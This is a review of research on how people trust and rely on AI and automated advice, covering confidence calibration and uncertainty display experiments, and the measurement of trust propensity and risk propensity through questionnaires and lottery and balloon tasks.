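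Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. They found no significant difference in trust, whether measured by questionnaire or by behaviour. The evidence for no average difference was strong for behaviour but ambiguous for questionnaires, and the results varied widely from study to study. These findings make a general prejudice for or against machines unlikely. They don't rule out aversion or appreciation in a given situation, since the studies date from 2003 to 2024 and many weren't about advice.

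A popular explanation for the harsh reaction to errors is that people expect machines to be perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues' students did start out trusting the automation, and Alan Wagner, one of the researchers on the robot study, concluded that people think robots "would never make mistakes". If people believe this, a single error proves them wrong, whereas they already know that humans make mistakes.

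People in these experiments often start with modest expectations. Those who had never seen Dietvorst and colleagues' model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3 out of 5 in the first study and 3.75 in the largest one. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) compared support from a human, a conventional decision aid and an AI on loan decisions, X-rays and process control. Participants trusted the human more than either machine. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that people judge agents less competent than humans who perform equally well. A belief that automation is perfect therefore looks like a weak account of what most people expect, though it may still explain how some individuals react, and there are scales for measuring it.

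People may also think that a human can learn from a mistake but an algorithm will repeat it. That belief would justify a bigger reaction to the algorithm's error, even from someone who never expected perfection. It may have been a fair assumption about a fixed formula for scoring applicants.

### When an AI states how confident it is

An autopilot or an alarm gives little indication of when it is likely to be wrong. Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer, which people can in principle use to decide when to rely on the system, but only if the scores are accurate.

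In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, and only its average stated confidence differed between participants.

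| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and an underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. Either error lowered their accuracy by roughly 5 points. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem. Ratings of trust in the AI were about the same in all three groups, so this is another case where reliance changed but reported trust did not.

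In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues disclosed whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave feedback on its answers during a practice phase. About three-quarters of participants then recognised the AI's over- or underconfidence. With the overconfident AI, people accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. The AI's answers were as accurate as before, so participants should have subtracted 10 points from its confidence scores without changing their view of the answers. Instead, their average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4.

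This study randomly assigned people to an AI within each experiment, but it measured the effect of disclosure by comparing the second experiment with the first. If the later volunteers happened to be warier of AI, that trait could explain some of the drop in trust, though the drop is large enough that it probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Uncertainty in language models' answers

A language model's answer may contain a dozen claims, and a single score can't show which are solid and which are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty. Each of 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions, each with the help of a prepared answer from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers picked the questions so that the model was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw a single uncertainty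 bar for the whole answer, another saw the answer as a diagram of reasoning steps with a score for each, and a third saw individual words shaded red according to how uncertain the model had been when it produced them. A fourth group saw no uncertainty display. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

The first two columns below give the shares of the model's right answers and wrong answers that people accepted. One can use these to calculate sensitivity (*d′*, how well people told right answers from wrong ones) and bias (*c*, where a lower number means people accepted answers more readily), treating each group's averages as if they came from one person.

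| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | −0.49 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 | −0.43 | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 0.87 | −0.48 | 65% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 1.02 | −0.69 | 65% |

Shading the doubtful words made people *more* likely to accept the answer. Acceptance rose for right and wrong answers alike, so the shading seems to have shifted bias, and accuracy didn't improve. The effect barely reached statistical significance and was one of many that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, so it needs replication. People may have accepted more answers because shading a few words red made the rest look verified. The differences in *d′* don't mean much, because the researchers found no significant evidence that any display changed how strongly acceptance depended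 on whether the model was right.

The diagram of reasoning steps had a different effect. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web less (25% against 34%). This resembles the reduced checking in the flight simulators, but people who saw the diagram accepted no more wrong answers than the group that checked more. Checking less apparently did no harm, perhaps because the checks weren't much use. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and being very confident, but got half the questions right.

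These results don't show that uncertainty displays are useless. The scores came from methods that often make a model look more certain than it should, and the researchers deliberately kept the flawed scores to reflect current practice. The displays also differed in visual form (a bar, a diagram and red shading), not only in level of detail. The wording used to express doubt can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty" did.

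### Telling people about a system's limits

Another approach is to describe an AI's weaknesses before people use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK who judged an AI's predictions about skin cancer. Everyone rated 15 predictions, each shown with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the AI. The five groups differed only in their introduction. One group saw no examples, and three others each saw either confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot.

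That warning was about as vivid as a disclosure can be, but its effects were small. It made a reliable difference to people's ratings of individual predictions only in comparison with the group that had seen no examples. On a general questionnaire about trust in the AI, differences between groups disappeared once the analysis included trust propensity and a few other characteristics. Ventura and colleagues took this as a sign that the groups had differed from the start.

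People didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This is less surprising given that participants never learned which predictions were correct, although they could look for inconsistencies between the scores and the map. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants and those in Li and colleagues' second experiment did see results, and their opinions of the machine changed.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases a person happens to see matter more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's case-by-case trust was from the AI's actual performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. The 31% is inflated, however, because the AI did better on some sets than on others, so the distance between trust and performance would vary from set to set even if everyone gave identical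 ratings. For trust itself, the figures were much closer, at about 6% for the set and 5% for the introduction.

The study measured only ratings, so it can't show whether the warning would have changed what people did about a suspicious mole. Disclosure had a clearer effect in a study by Metzger and others, which Villavicencio and colleagues mention. In that study, plain-language disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. Before recommending such disclaimers, one would want to know whether they also put people off correct answers, as happened in Li and colleagues' second experiment.

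### Which error is more common with AI advice?

Recent results differ. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, when the AI was right, people who disagreed with it took its advice only 34% of the time, which is severe under-reliance. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, people who saw no uncertainty display accepted 52% of the model's wrong answers, which seems to be severe over-reliance.

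Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted. Berger and colleagues looked only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed, while some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants would have given the same wrong answer without help. The procedure probably explains another part, since people who answer first may anchor on their own answer. People who see the AI's answer first need a reason to reject it, and on a hard medical question most people don't have one. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that making people commit to their own answer first reduces over-reliance, and some designers recommend it for this reason. Judging by the pooled data, though, it may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

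### Better systems deserve more reliance

Whether a habit counts as an error also depends on how accurate the AI is. Villavicencio and colleagues chose the questions in their study so that the model got half of them wrong. Participants who normally use a model that is right most of the time may have been in the habit of accepting its answers, which looks like over-reliance when half the answers are wrong.

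Participants without an uncertainty display accepted 83% of the system's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. Suppose they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates when using more accurate systems, on questions with two possible answers.

| Accuracy of the AI | Final accuracy with these habits | Final accuracy if people always accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 66% | 50% |
| 80% | 76% | 80% |
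| 95% | 81% | 95% |

People's selectiveness raised accuracy by 16 points with the AI in the experiment, but the same selectiveness would lower it by 14 points with an AI that is right 95% of the time. Selectiveness would stop helping at an AI accuracy of about 74%. Above that, people who can't get better at spotting errors would do best to accept everything, and what the experiment recorded as over-reliance would become under-reliance.

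Real people would presumably adjust somewhat, and the errors might change too. A stronger system's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. That is a further reason to accept its answers if users have no other way to catch mistakes, but also a reason to want an independent check where mistakes are dangerous. People also give stronger systems harder work, so reliance should depend on the system's accuracy on the task at hand, which may be much lower than on the tasks where it earned its reputation.

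The same reasoning applies to checking. A check is worth making if

(1 − *a*) × *k* × *L* > *C*,

where *a* is the system's accuracy, *k* the chance that the check catches and corrects an error, *L* the loss from an uncorrected error and *C* the cost of the check. Suppose each check takes a minute and catches half of all errors. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, people spend ten minutes for every error they catch. With one that is right 98% of the time, they spend 100 minutes. That is a waste if the aid is sorting holiday photos and cheap if it is looking for tumours. So some decline in checking as systems improve is what a careful person would choose, and an experimenter can call it complacency only after working out what the missed errors cost.

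Much of the evidence on AI advice comes from systems that were weak by design or are now outdated. The AI in Li and colleagues' city task was right 70% of the time, and there are now far stronger models than GPT-4o mini. People may well continue to take confidence scores at face value, or to think less of an AI's answers after learning that its scores don't match its accuracy, as these studies found. But how often people should follow an AI has to be worked out again for each new system and task.

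## How is trust propensity measured?

Researchers infer trust propensity from questionnaires because they can't observe it directly. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "My tendency to trust others is high", usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The researcher then averages the answers, after reversing the scores for negative statements so that agreeing with "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems" lowers the average. *Qualitative meta-analysis of propensity to trust measurement* (Patent and Searle, 2019) found 26 such questionnaires in 179 studies, counting only those about trusting people.

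### The main questionnaires

The psychologist Julian Rotter published the classic trust propensity scale in 1967. He saw trust propensity as a general expectation that one can rely on other people's word. Many of the scale's 25 items concern particular groups, such as politicians, parents and salespeople. In 2013, Frazier, Johnson and Fainshmidt drew on earlier scales to produce one with four items about people in general.

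McKnight and others reworded their earlier scales about people to apply to technology. They separate a *trusting stance*, which means trusting a technology until there is a reason not to, from *faith in general technology*, the belief that most technologies work well. Someone who thinks most gadgets are badly made but still gives each new one a chance would score high on trusting stance and low on faith in general technology.

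The scale by Merritt et al. (2013) is about machines. Jessup et al. (2019) reworded an existing scale about technology to make one about automated agents. Körber's three items about automated systems are part of a longer questionnaire on trust in automation. The most thorough of these projects is probably *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* by Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024). They collected 609 items from 52 existing trust scales and found that only 315 fitted their definition of trust propensity or its parts. They cut these to 47, tested them on 669 people in Britain, and produced a 14-item scale and a 6-item one, both called PTT-A.

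| Scale | Target | Items | Sample item | Reported reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotter | People, including particular groups | 25 | "Most elected public officials are really sincere in their campaign promises" | Often below 0.70 |
| Frazier and colleagues | People in general | 4 | "My tendency to trust others is high" | Consistently good in four studies |
| McKnight and others, trusting stance | Technology in general | 3 | "I usually trust a technology until it gives me a reason not to" | High for the version about people |
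| McKnight and others, faith in general technology | Technology in general | 4 | "A large majority of technologies are excellent" | High for the version about people |
| Merritt and others | Machines | 6 | "It is easy for me to trust machines to do their job" | – |
| Jessup and others | Automated agents | 6 | "Generally, I trust automated agents" | Higher than for the wording about technology |
| Körber, propensity items | Automated systems | 3 | "Automated systems generally work well" | 0.78 |
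| Scholz and colleagues, PTT-A | Automated technology | 14 or 6 | "Automated technological systems are very capable" (from the pool) | 0.86 or 0.96 for the pool, depending on the statistic |

A scale's name is not a reliable guide to the items in it. For example, Goroza and colleagues use McKnight and others' trusting stance items in their sorting-game study but call them "Propensity to Trust in Machines". Merritt and others use almost the same name for a different set of items.

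### What the items cover

Patent and Searle sorted the items of all 26 scales by theme. The most common theme was faith in human nature, followed by cautiousness and direct statements about one's own tendency to trust. Some scales also had items about particular roles or institutions, which are a problem for a trait measure because events can change the answers. If people think less of politicians after a scandal, they will score lower on Rotter's scale even if they are as willing as before to trust a stranger.

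It is also hard to write items that measure propensity rather than trust. Dragostinov, Harðardóttir and colleagues, in *Preliminary Psychometric Scale Development Using the Mixed Methods Delphi Technique*, started with 178 items from existing scales. Six researchers cut them to 47, and a panel of 28 experts then rated the relevance of each to check *content validity*, or whether the items match the concept. This led to a final list of 33. The researchers threw out "I trust others" because they judged that it measured trust, not propensity. Frazier and colleagues' "My tendency to trust others is high" differs from it by little more than the word "tendency", and probably few people filling in a form would notice the difference.

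Measures also differ in whether they treat trust propensity as one thing or several. Zhang (2021), in *Assessing Two Dimensions of Interpersonal Trust*, separates a person's own readiness to trust from their view of how trustworthy others are. Scholz and colleagues include both in their definition, and their items cover a trusting stance and the beliefs that machines are competent, benevolent and honest. In their data, these four parts had a typical correlation of 0.78, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance the items shared, so they recommend a single score. Studies of Rotter's scale, however, have found two to four separate dimensions. Both results are plausible, since Rotter's items range from parents to politicians, while Scholz and colleagues chose theirs to fit one definition.

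When asked directly, participants told Scholz and colleagues that about 35% of the items on benevolence and integrity didn't seem answerable for technology. The researchers kept these items because people's answers to them followed much the same pattern as their answers to the rest.

Researchers also disagree about negative items. A person who tends to agree with any statement will get a high score if every item is positive, and mixing in negative items corrects for this. But Patent and Searle suspect that negative items measure a separate readiness to distrust, and they advise researchers to score them separately or drop them. Scholz and colleagues cite evidence that the propensities to trust and distrust aren't separate, even if trust and distrust in a particular system are, and they mix positive and negative items.

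Some trust propensity scales include risk, which makes them awkward to use in experiments that also measure risk propensity. Scholz and colleagues define a trusting stance partly as a willingness to accept uncertainty and risk, and a scale by Ashleigh and others has four items on risk aversion. If scores on such a scale correlate with risk propensity, some of the correlation may come from asking similar questions twice. Frazier and colleagues' four items avoid most of this overlap.

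### Complacency potential and the perfect automation schema

*Complacency potential* is a person's tendency to monitor machines carelessly, as participants did in the flight-simulator studies. It differs from trust propensity because, regardless of how much people trust a machine, they may watch it closely out of habit or carelessly because they are busy.

The first scale of complacency potential, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993, didn't separate it very well from trust propensity. Its items are largely about how reliable and safe people find everyday devices such as cash machines, and trust was one of the factors the researchers found in the answers. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt et al., 2019) introduced a new scale, with one set of items about handing over tasks to reduce workload and another about how much monitoring automation needs. Both sets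 proved distinct from trust propensity. Only the monitoring items were related to how complacent people said they would be in hypothetical situations, with a correlation of 0.42 in magnitude, and they predicted this better than the study's other measures of individual differences could on their own. The workload items were moderately related to the 1993 scale, but the monitoring items were not, which suggests that the older scale misses the attitudes most relevant to complacency. However, people's answers about hypothetical situations are weaker evidence of complacency than failures they actually missed.

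The *perfect automation schema* is the belief that automation works perfectly or not at all, which some researchers use to explain why people react harshly to a machine's errors. Merritt, Unnerstall and others published a scale for it in 2015. One set of items measures high expectations (automation will nearly always be right), and the other measures all-or-none thinking (a system that makes an error is broken). In two studies, people filled in the scale and then worked with imperfect automated aids. The two sets of answers were weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking was associated with a bigger loss of trust after errors.

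Trust propensity concerns a person's initial trust, while all-or-none thinking concerns how far that trust drops when something goes wrong. Two people with the same propensity score could therefore begin an experiment with equal trust and end it with very different levels. People can believe that a machine that makes mistakes is a bad machine without having expected it to be perfect. All-or-none thinking could therefore also explain why Dietvorst and colleagues' participants lost confidence in the forecasting model despite their modest expectations.

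### Reliability: do the answers agree, and do they last?

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers usually report *internal consistency*, which is how well the answers to different items agree with one another at a single sitting. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form,

α = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*],

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. An alpha of 0 means that the items have nothing in common, and 1 means that they are interchangeable. Across the studies that Patent and Searle reviewed, alpha averaged 0.78 but ranged from 0.40 to 0.97. Many researchers accept anything above 0.70, although a standard textbook asks for 0.80.

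Alpha rises with the number of items, so it can mislead when scales differ in length. If items correlate at 0.4 on average, three of them give an alpha of 0.67, six give 0.80 and fourteen give 0.90. Scholz and colleagues report an alpha of 0.96 for their pool of 47 items, which sounds much better than the 0.67 for GESIS's *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)*, a three-item measure of trust in people that takes about 30 seconds. But working backwards through the formula, the average correlation between items is about 0.34 in the pool and 0.40 in the short scale. For Rotter's 25 items to give an alpha below 0.70, as Patent and Searle say they often do, the average correlation must be under 0.09. Those items have very little to do with one another. (Scholz and colleagues also report a different statistic, omega, of 0.86 for the general factor in their pool. Körber's 0.78 is an omega too.)

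A high alpha can also come from asking the same thing repeatedly. Patent and Searle point out that items containing the word "trust" resemble one another just because they share it, which raises alpha without adding information, and they recommend scales that avoid the word. Avoiding it is easier in items about people than in items about machines. Without the word, an item about machines tends to become an opinion on how good they are, like Körber's "Automated systems generally work well", and such opinions probably depend more on experience.

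Alpha also doesn't show whether people's scores stay stable over time, as scores for a trait should. Researchers check this with *test-retest stability*, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. The GESIS scale does better on this measure, at 0.78, so its modest alpha reflects its short length more than instability in what it measures. Scholz and colleagues gave PTT-A to some of their participants again about a year later. They call its stability acceptable and compare it to that of agreeableness, a standard personality trait. This is good evidence that PTT-A measures more than a passing mood.

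A retest correlation is weaker evidence that the score is independent of experience, because it shows whether people keep their places relative to one another. If a year of better software raised everybody's score by one point, the correlation would not change. People's experience is also fairly stable, since someone who works with machines every day this year will most likely do so next year.

### Validity: do the scores mean what they should?

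A questionnaire can produce consistent answers and still measure the wrong thing. One test is *predictive validity*, which is whether scores predict what the trait should affect. Scholz and colleagues ran this test over three sessions. Participants answered the personality questionnaires first and the trust propensity items later, then watched short videos of two robots. They rated how trustworthy each robot was and whether they would want to use it. They also imagined having £10 and sending some of it to a stranger or an unfamiliar robot. The amount sent would triple, and the recipient could send some back.

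Propensity to trust machines predicted the robot ratings better than propensity to trust people did. Adding it to propensity to trust people explained another 1 to 17 percentage points of the variation, depending on the outcome. Adding it to affinity for technology (roughly, enjoying gadgets and wanting to understand them) explained another 1 to 8 points, so the scale measures more than enthusiasm for technology. The advantage disappeared in the money game, where both kinds of propensity predicted how much people sent, but neither was a better predictor for its own kind of partner.

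The ratings came from a trust questionnaire, and some of the items in the PTT-A pool came from scales measuring trust in a specific system. When two questionnaires contain similar statements, similar answers may only show that people are consistent. The game doesn't have this problem, but it was imaginary, and Scholz and colleagues doubt that it resembles the jobs people really do with machines. Evans and Revelle (2008), in *Survey and behavioral measurements of interpersonal trust*, also paired a questionnaire with an investment game, on the view that differences between people can predict trusting behaviour. Whether the scales are sound is a separate question from how well their scores predict trust and reliance in real tasks.

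Scores should also mean the same thing in different groups, a property called *measurement invariance*, which can hold to different degrees. The items of the GESIS scale relate to the underlying trait in the same way in Britain and Germany, which is enough to compare correlations between the two countries. Comparing averages also requires that people with equal propensity give equal answers in both countries. Tan and Schoorman (2025), in *Towards a psychometrically sound and culturally invariant measure of propensity to trust*, present what they describe as the first culturally invariant propensity scale, which also passed this stricter test. Such a scale would be useful in an online experiment that recruits from several countries, because otherwise a difference in average scores between nationalities might only reflect how they answer questionnaires.

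### People, machines or one kind of system?

Scholz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between propensity to trust people and propensity to trust machines, so the two share about 20% of their variation. Honesty and humility correlate positively only with propensity to trust people, and affinity for technology only with propensity to trust machines. For an experiment with an automated aid, a questionnaire about trust in people is therefore a poor substitute for one about trust in machines, even if it is better tested.

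Jessup and others tested whether the questions should be even narrower, using 55 people who filled in three questionnaires and played a betting game with a small humanoid robot. Replacing "technology" with "automated agent" made the items more consistent with one another. The reworded scale was also the only one to predict both how trustworthy people found the robot and how much they bet on it. This makes sense, because a person who reads "technology" may think of a phone or a dishwasher.

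With only 55 people, though, the result doesn't show that the other scales were much worse. A simple correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant. If one scale correlated at 0.30 and another at 0.24, only the first would count as a predictor, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

Narrower questions have a more basic drawback. An experimenter could ask the image-checkers about machines in general, then about image-recognition software, and finally about the aid they are going to use. The answers would probably predict their trust in the aid better at each step, but the last question would simply measure that trust, so the experimenter would learn nothing about why people differ. Even answers to the middle question depend heavily on what software each person has used. Scholz and colleagues accept that experience plays a part for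 machines as a whole, and think of propensity to trust machines as general trust propensity plus whatever a person has learned from using technology. They advise against making scales so narrow that the scores become hard to interpret.

An experimenter who only wants to account for differences that participants brought to the study can use a fairly narrow scale, since past experience is one of those differences. A narrow scale is harder to defend in a study that claims to show the effect of a lasting trait. Such a study could also include Frazier and colleagues' four items and separately ask how much participants have used similar systems.

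### Questionnaires for AI and language models

A questionnaire about automation can be quickly adapted to AI by changing a word. In *Trusting the Machine*, Karg, Jäger and Asprion (2025) replaced "automated" with "AI" in Körber's three propensity items and gave them to students at a Swiss university in a study of trust in generative AI based on language models. The 105 students in the analysis scored just below the middle of the scale on average, with no significant difference between men (2.92 out of 5) and women (2.82).

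They didn't check whether the reworded items still agreed with one another, because the original was reliable and their sample was small. But the reliability figure of 0.78 is for the original wording. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a study of how researchers have used and altered Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire, cautions that changing parts of a validated measure can easily undo its validation. There are also gaps in the validation of the original, Körber's questionnaire. The expert checklist in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) credits it with reporting reliability and validity, but not with a follow-up test of its factor structure, and notes that two items were added after the whole analysis. Jessup and others also changed the target of an existing scale, but they tested the new wording against the old.

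One of Karg and colleagues' results shows why such checks matter. More conscientious students were less inclined to trust AI, whereas Scholz and colleagues had found that more conscientious people were more inclined to trust automated technology. Conscientious people may trust automation in general but not language models, whose mistakes can be hard to spot. The difference may also come from the samples (Karg's students and Scholz's adults, who averaged about 50), from the analysis, or from three items that no longer measure quite what they used to. Finding out which explanation is right would require giving both questionnaires to the same people.

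Karg and colleagues also excluded four students who had never used generative AI or didn't say whether they had, because they doubted the quality of these students' answers. This is sensible if the aim is to learn what users think. But trust propensity is supposed to be the readiness to trust a particular system *before* knowing anything about it. If only experienced users can answer the questions properly, their answers must partly describe their experience.

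The problem is worse for AI than for most machines because AI changes so quickly. Whether AI systems generally work well is close to a question of fact, and the answer has changed in the past few years. A participant who agrees more strongly now that they work well may simply be better informed. This matters little within one experiment, where everybody answers in the same week, but differences in average scores between years aren't good evidence that people have become more trusting by nature.

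## How is risk propensity measured?

Researchers measure trust propensity almost entirely with questionnaires. They can measure risk propensity with questionnaires too, or by letting people gamble for real money and counting their risky choices. Many economists prefer gambles because people can call themselves daring on a questionnaire without risking any money. The two methods often give different results for the same person, so experimenters have to choose between them carefully.

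### Asking people about risk

The shortest questionnaire has one question, which people answer by rating how willing they generally are to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, tested this question in a large survey and in an experiment at people's homes, where the answers predicted people's choices between paid lotteries. Huffman's summary of the paper gives the samples as about 22,000 people living in Germany for the survey and 450 for the experiment. A similar single question, GESIS's *Risk Proneness Short Scale (R-1)*, takes under ten seconds and has a test-retest correlation of 0.76.

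Meertens and Lion's Risk Propensity Scale (2008) has seven items that people rate from 1 to 9, including "Safety first" and "I take risks regularly". Averaging seven answers reduces the effect of a misread question. But not all the items are about risk in general, since one is about health and another is about disliking not knowing what will happen. A person who hates not knowing may be uneasy with an opaque image aid for that reason alone, even if they are happy to gamble.

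The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT, gives separate scores for financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks. People rate how likely they would be to do things such as go white-water rafting when the river is high. The 2006 version has 30 items. *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (Hass, 2019) included the scale in a study of trust in an automated aid for medical screening.

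*General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) criticises scales that ask how likely people are to do something when the aim is to learn what they prefer. A low rating for rafting, for example, may mean that someone fears the risk, can't swim or lives far from a river. The paper's alternative is six statements about being attracted to risk, one each for recreation, health, career, finance, safety and social situations.

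### One lottery choice

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) gave people ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier lottery B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both lotteries have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and that chance rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

In the fifth choice, where the chance is 50%, A pays $1.80 on average and B about $1.98. Someone who cares only about the average picks B, but someone who dislikes risk may pick A, giving up 18 cents on average to avoid an even chance of getting almost nothing. The table shows what one such participant might choose.

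| Choice | Chance of higher prize | Average payout of A | Average payout of B | Participant picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | A |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | A |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | A |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | A |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | B |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | B |

After all ten choices, the experimenter picks one at random and plays it for real. The score is the number of safe choices, which here is six. A risk-neutral person would score four, and a risk-seeking person would score lower.

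Holt and Laury also convert the score into a measure of risk aversion, *r*, by assuming that people value an amount of money *x* at

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0, twice the money is worth twice as much. If *r* is 0.5, the value grows with the square root of the amount. In the sixth choice, the average square root is then 1.35 for A and 1.30 for B, so the person picks A. In the seventh, it is 1.37 for A and 1.47 for B, so the person switches to B. A person who makes six safe choices could have any *r* from 0.41 to 0.68.

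At these stakes, about two-thirds of people made more than four safe choices. When the real prizes were 20 times as large, about four-fifths did. Multiplying *imaginary* prizes by 20, 50 or 90 made no significant difference. Most sessions ran the small, imaginary and large real stakes in that order, which could have affected the comparison. Holt and Laury later reported new data without this problem. If the result is right, a lottery score describes a person's attitude to risking a particular sum of money, and a list with imaginary prizes can't show how they would behave when a lot is at stake.

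### One balloon

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART), which Lejuez and others introduced in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002), people pump up balloons on a screen. Each pump adds 5 cents to a temporary account. Players can bank the money at any point and move on to the next balloon, but if the balloon bursts first, they lose the money in the temporary account. In the version that most researchers use, each balloon bursts at a random point between the first pump and the 128th. Players don't know this range.

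De Groot (2020), in *Burst Beliefs*, explains the odds. Suppose a player has pumped 29 times and has $1.45 in the account. The chance that the next pump bursts the balloon is 1 in 99, so on average that pump gains about 5 cents and loses 1.5. It is a good bet. By the 65th pump, the player has $3.20 to lose and the chance is 1 in 64, so the average loss slightly exceeds the average gain. Someone who plans to make *k* pumps will earn, on average,

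5 × *k* × (128 − *k*) ÷ 128 cents,

which peaks at $1.60 for 64 pumps.

The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst. If a player banks three balloons after 30, 35 and 40 pumps and two others burst at 12 and 38, the score is 35. Counting the burst balloons would make the player look more cautious than they were, because they may have meant to keep pumping. But excluding them removes many of the player's most daring attempts, because balloons burst more often when people pump more. Some researchers avoid this by having players choose the number of pumps in advance.

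Even a perfect count of pumps would be hard to interpret. De Groot reports that typical scores are between 26 and 35 pumps, far below the 64 that would earn the most. A player who aims for 50 pumps instead of 30 raises their average earnings from $1.15 to $1.52, so a high score may come from a good sense of the odds rather than a taste for risk. De Groot also notes that players have to learn the odds as they go, so the score depends partly on how well they learn. The score still gives some information about risk-taking, since riskier players in the original study also scored higher on sensation-seeking and impulsivity and reported more risky behaviour in their own lives.

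### Do the measures agree?

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest direct comparison of risk measures. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day completing 39 measures. These included self-ratings, gambles and other tasks, and reports of how often people smoked, drank or did other risky things. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

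The average correlation between a self-rating and a behavioural task was only 0.06. The tasks also barely correlated with one another. Frey and colleagues ranked participants from most to least daring on each task, and combining these rankings gave almost the same result as combining random ones.

*The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six of the behavioural tasks, using the same 1,507 people. The rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and the correlation between Holt and Laury's lotteries and the balloon task was 0.08. The share of people who counted as risk-seekers was zero on the balloon task and 79% on a card game. Pedroni and colleagues also fitted models of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, but the results didn't agree across tasks either.

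*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people who had answered more than once. The next table shows its results beside those of Frey and colleagues. The reliability column shows the estimated share of the variation between people that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Average correlation within kind (Frey and colleagues) | Average correlation within kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Six-month retest (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
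| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The self-ratings in Frey and colleagues' study probably agreed less because they included questionnaires on impulsivity and sensation-seeking. Whatever the reason, self-ratings are more stable than behavioural tasks and agree better with one another.

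Random error weakens the correlations between measures, but it seems to explain little of the gap between self-ratings and tasks. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With retest reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46, a correlation of 0.06 rises only to about 0.11. Frey and colleagues applied this correction to each pair of measures and found that the gap remained. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in how well measures agreed.

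Self-ratings may agree with one another because people like to describe themselves consistently, whether or not the description is true. Against this objection, Frey and colleagues cite evidence on impulsivity, a related trait. People's self-ratings of impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with ratings by others who know them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. The reported frequencies of risky acts also correlated better with self-ratings (0.13) than with tasks (0.03), but this is weaker support because these frequencies are self-reported too. A plausible explanation is that people answer a general question by recalling many episodes from their lives, while a task measures their response to one unfamiliar game.

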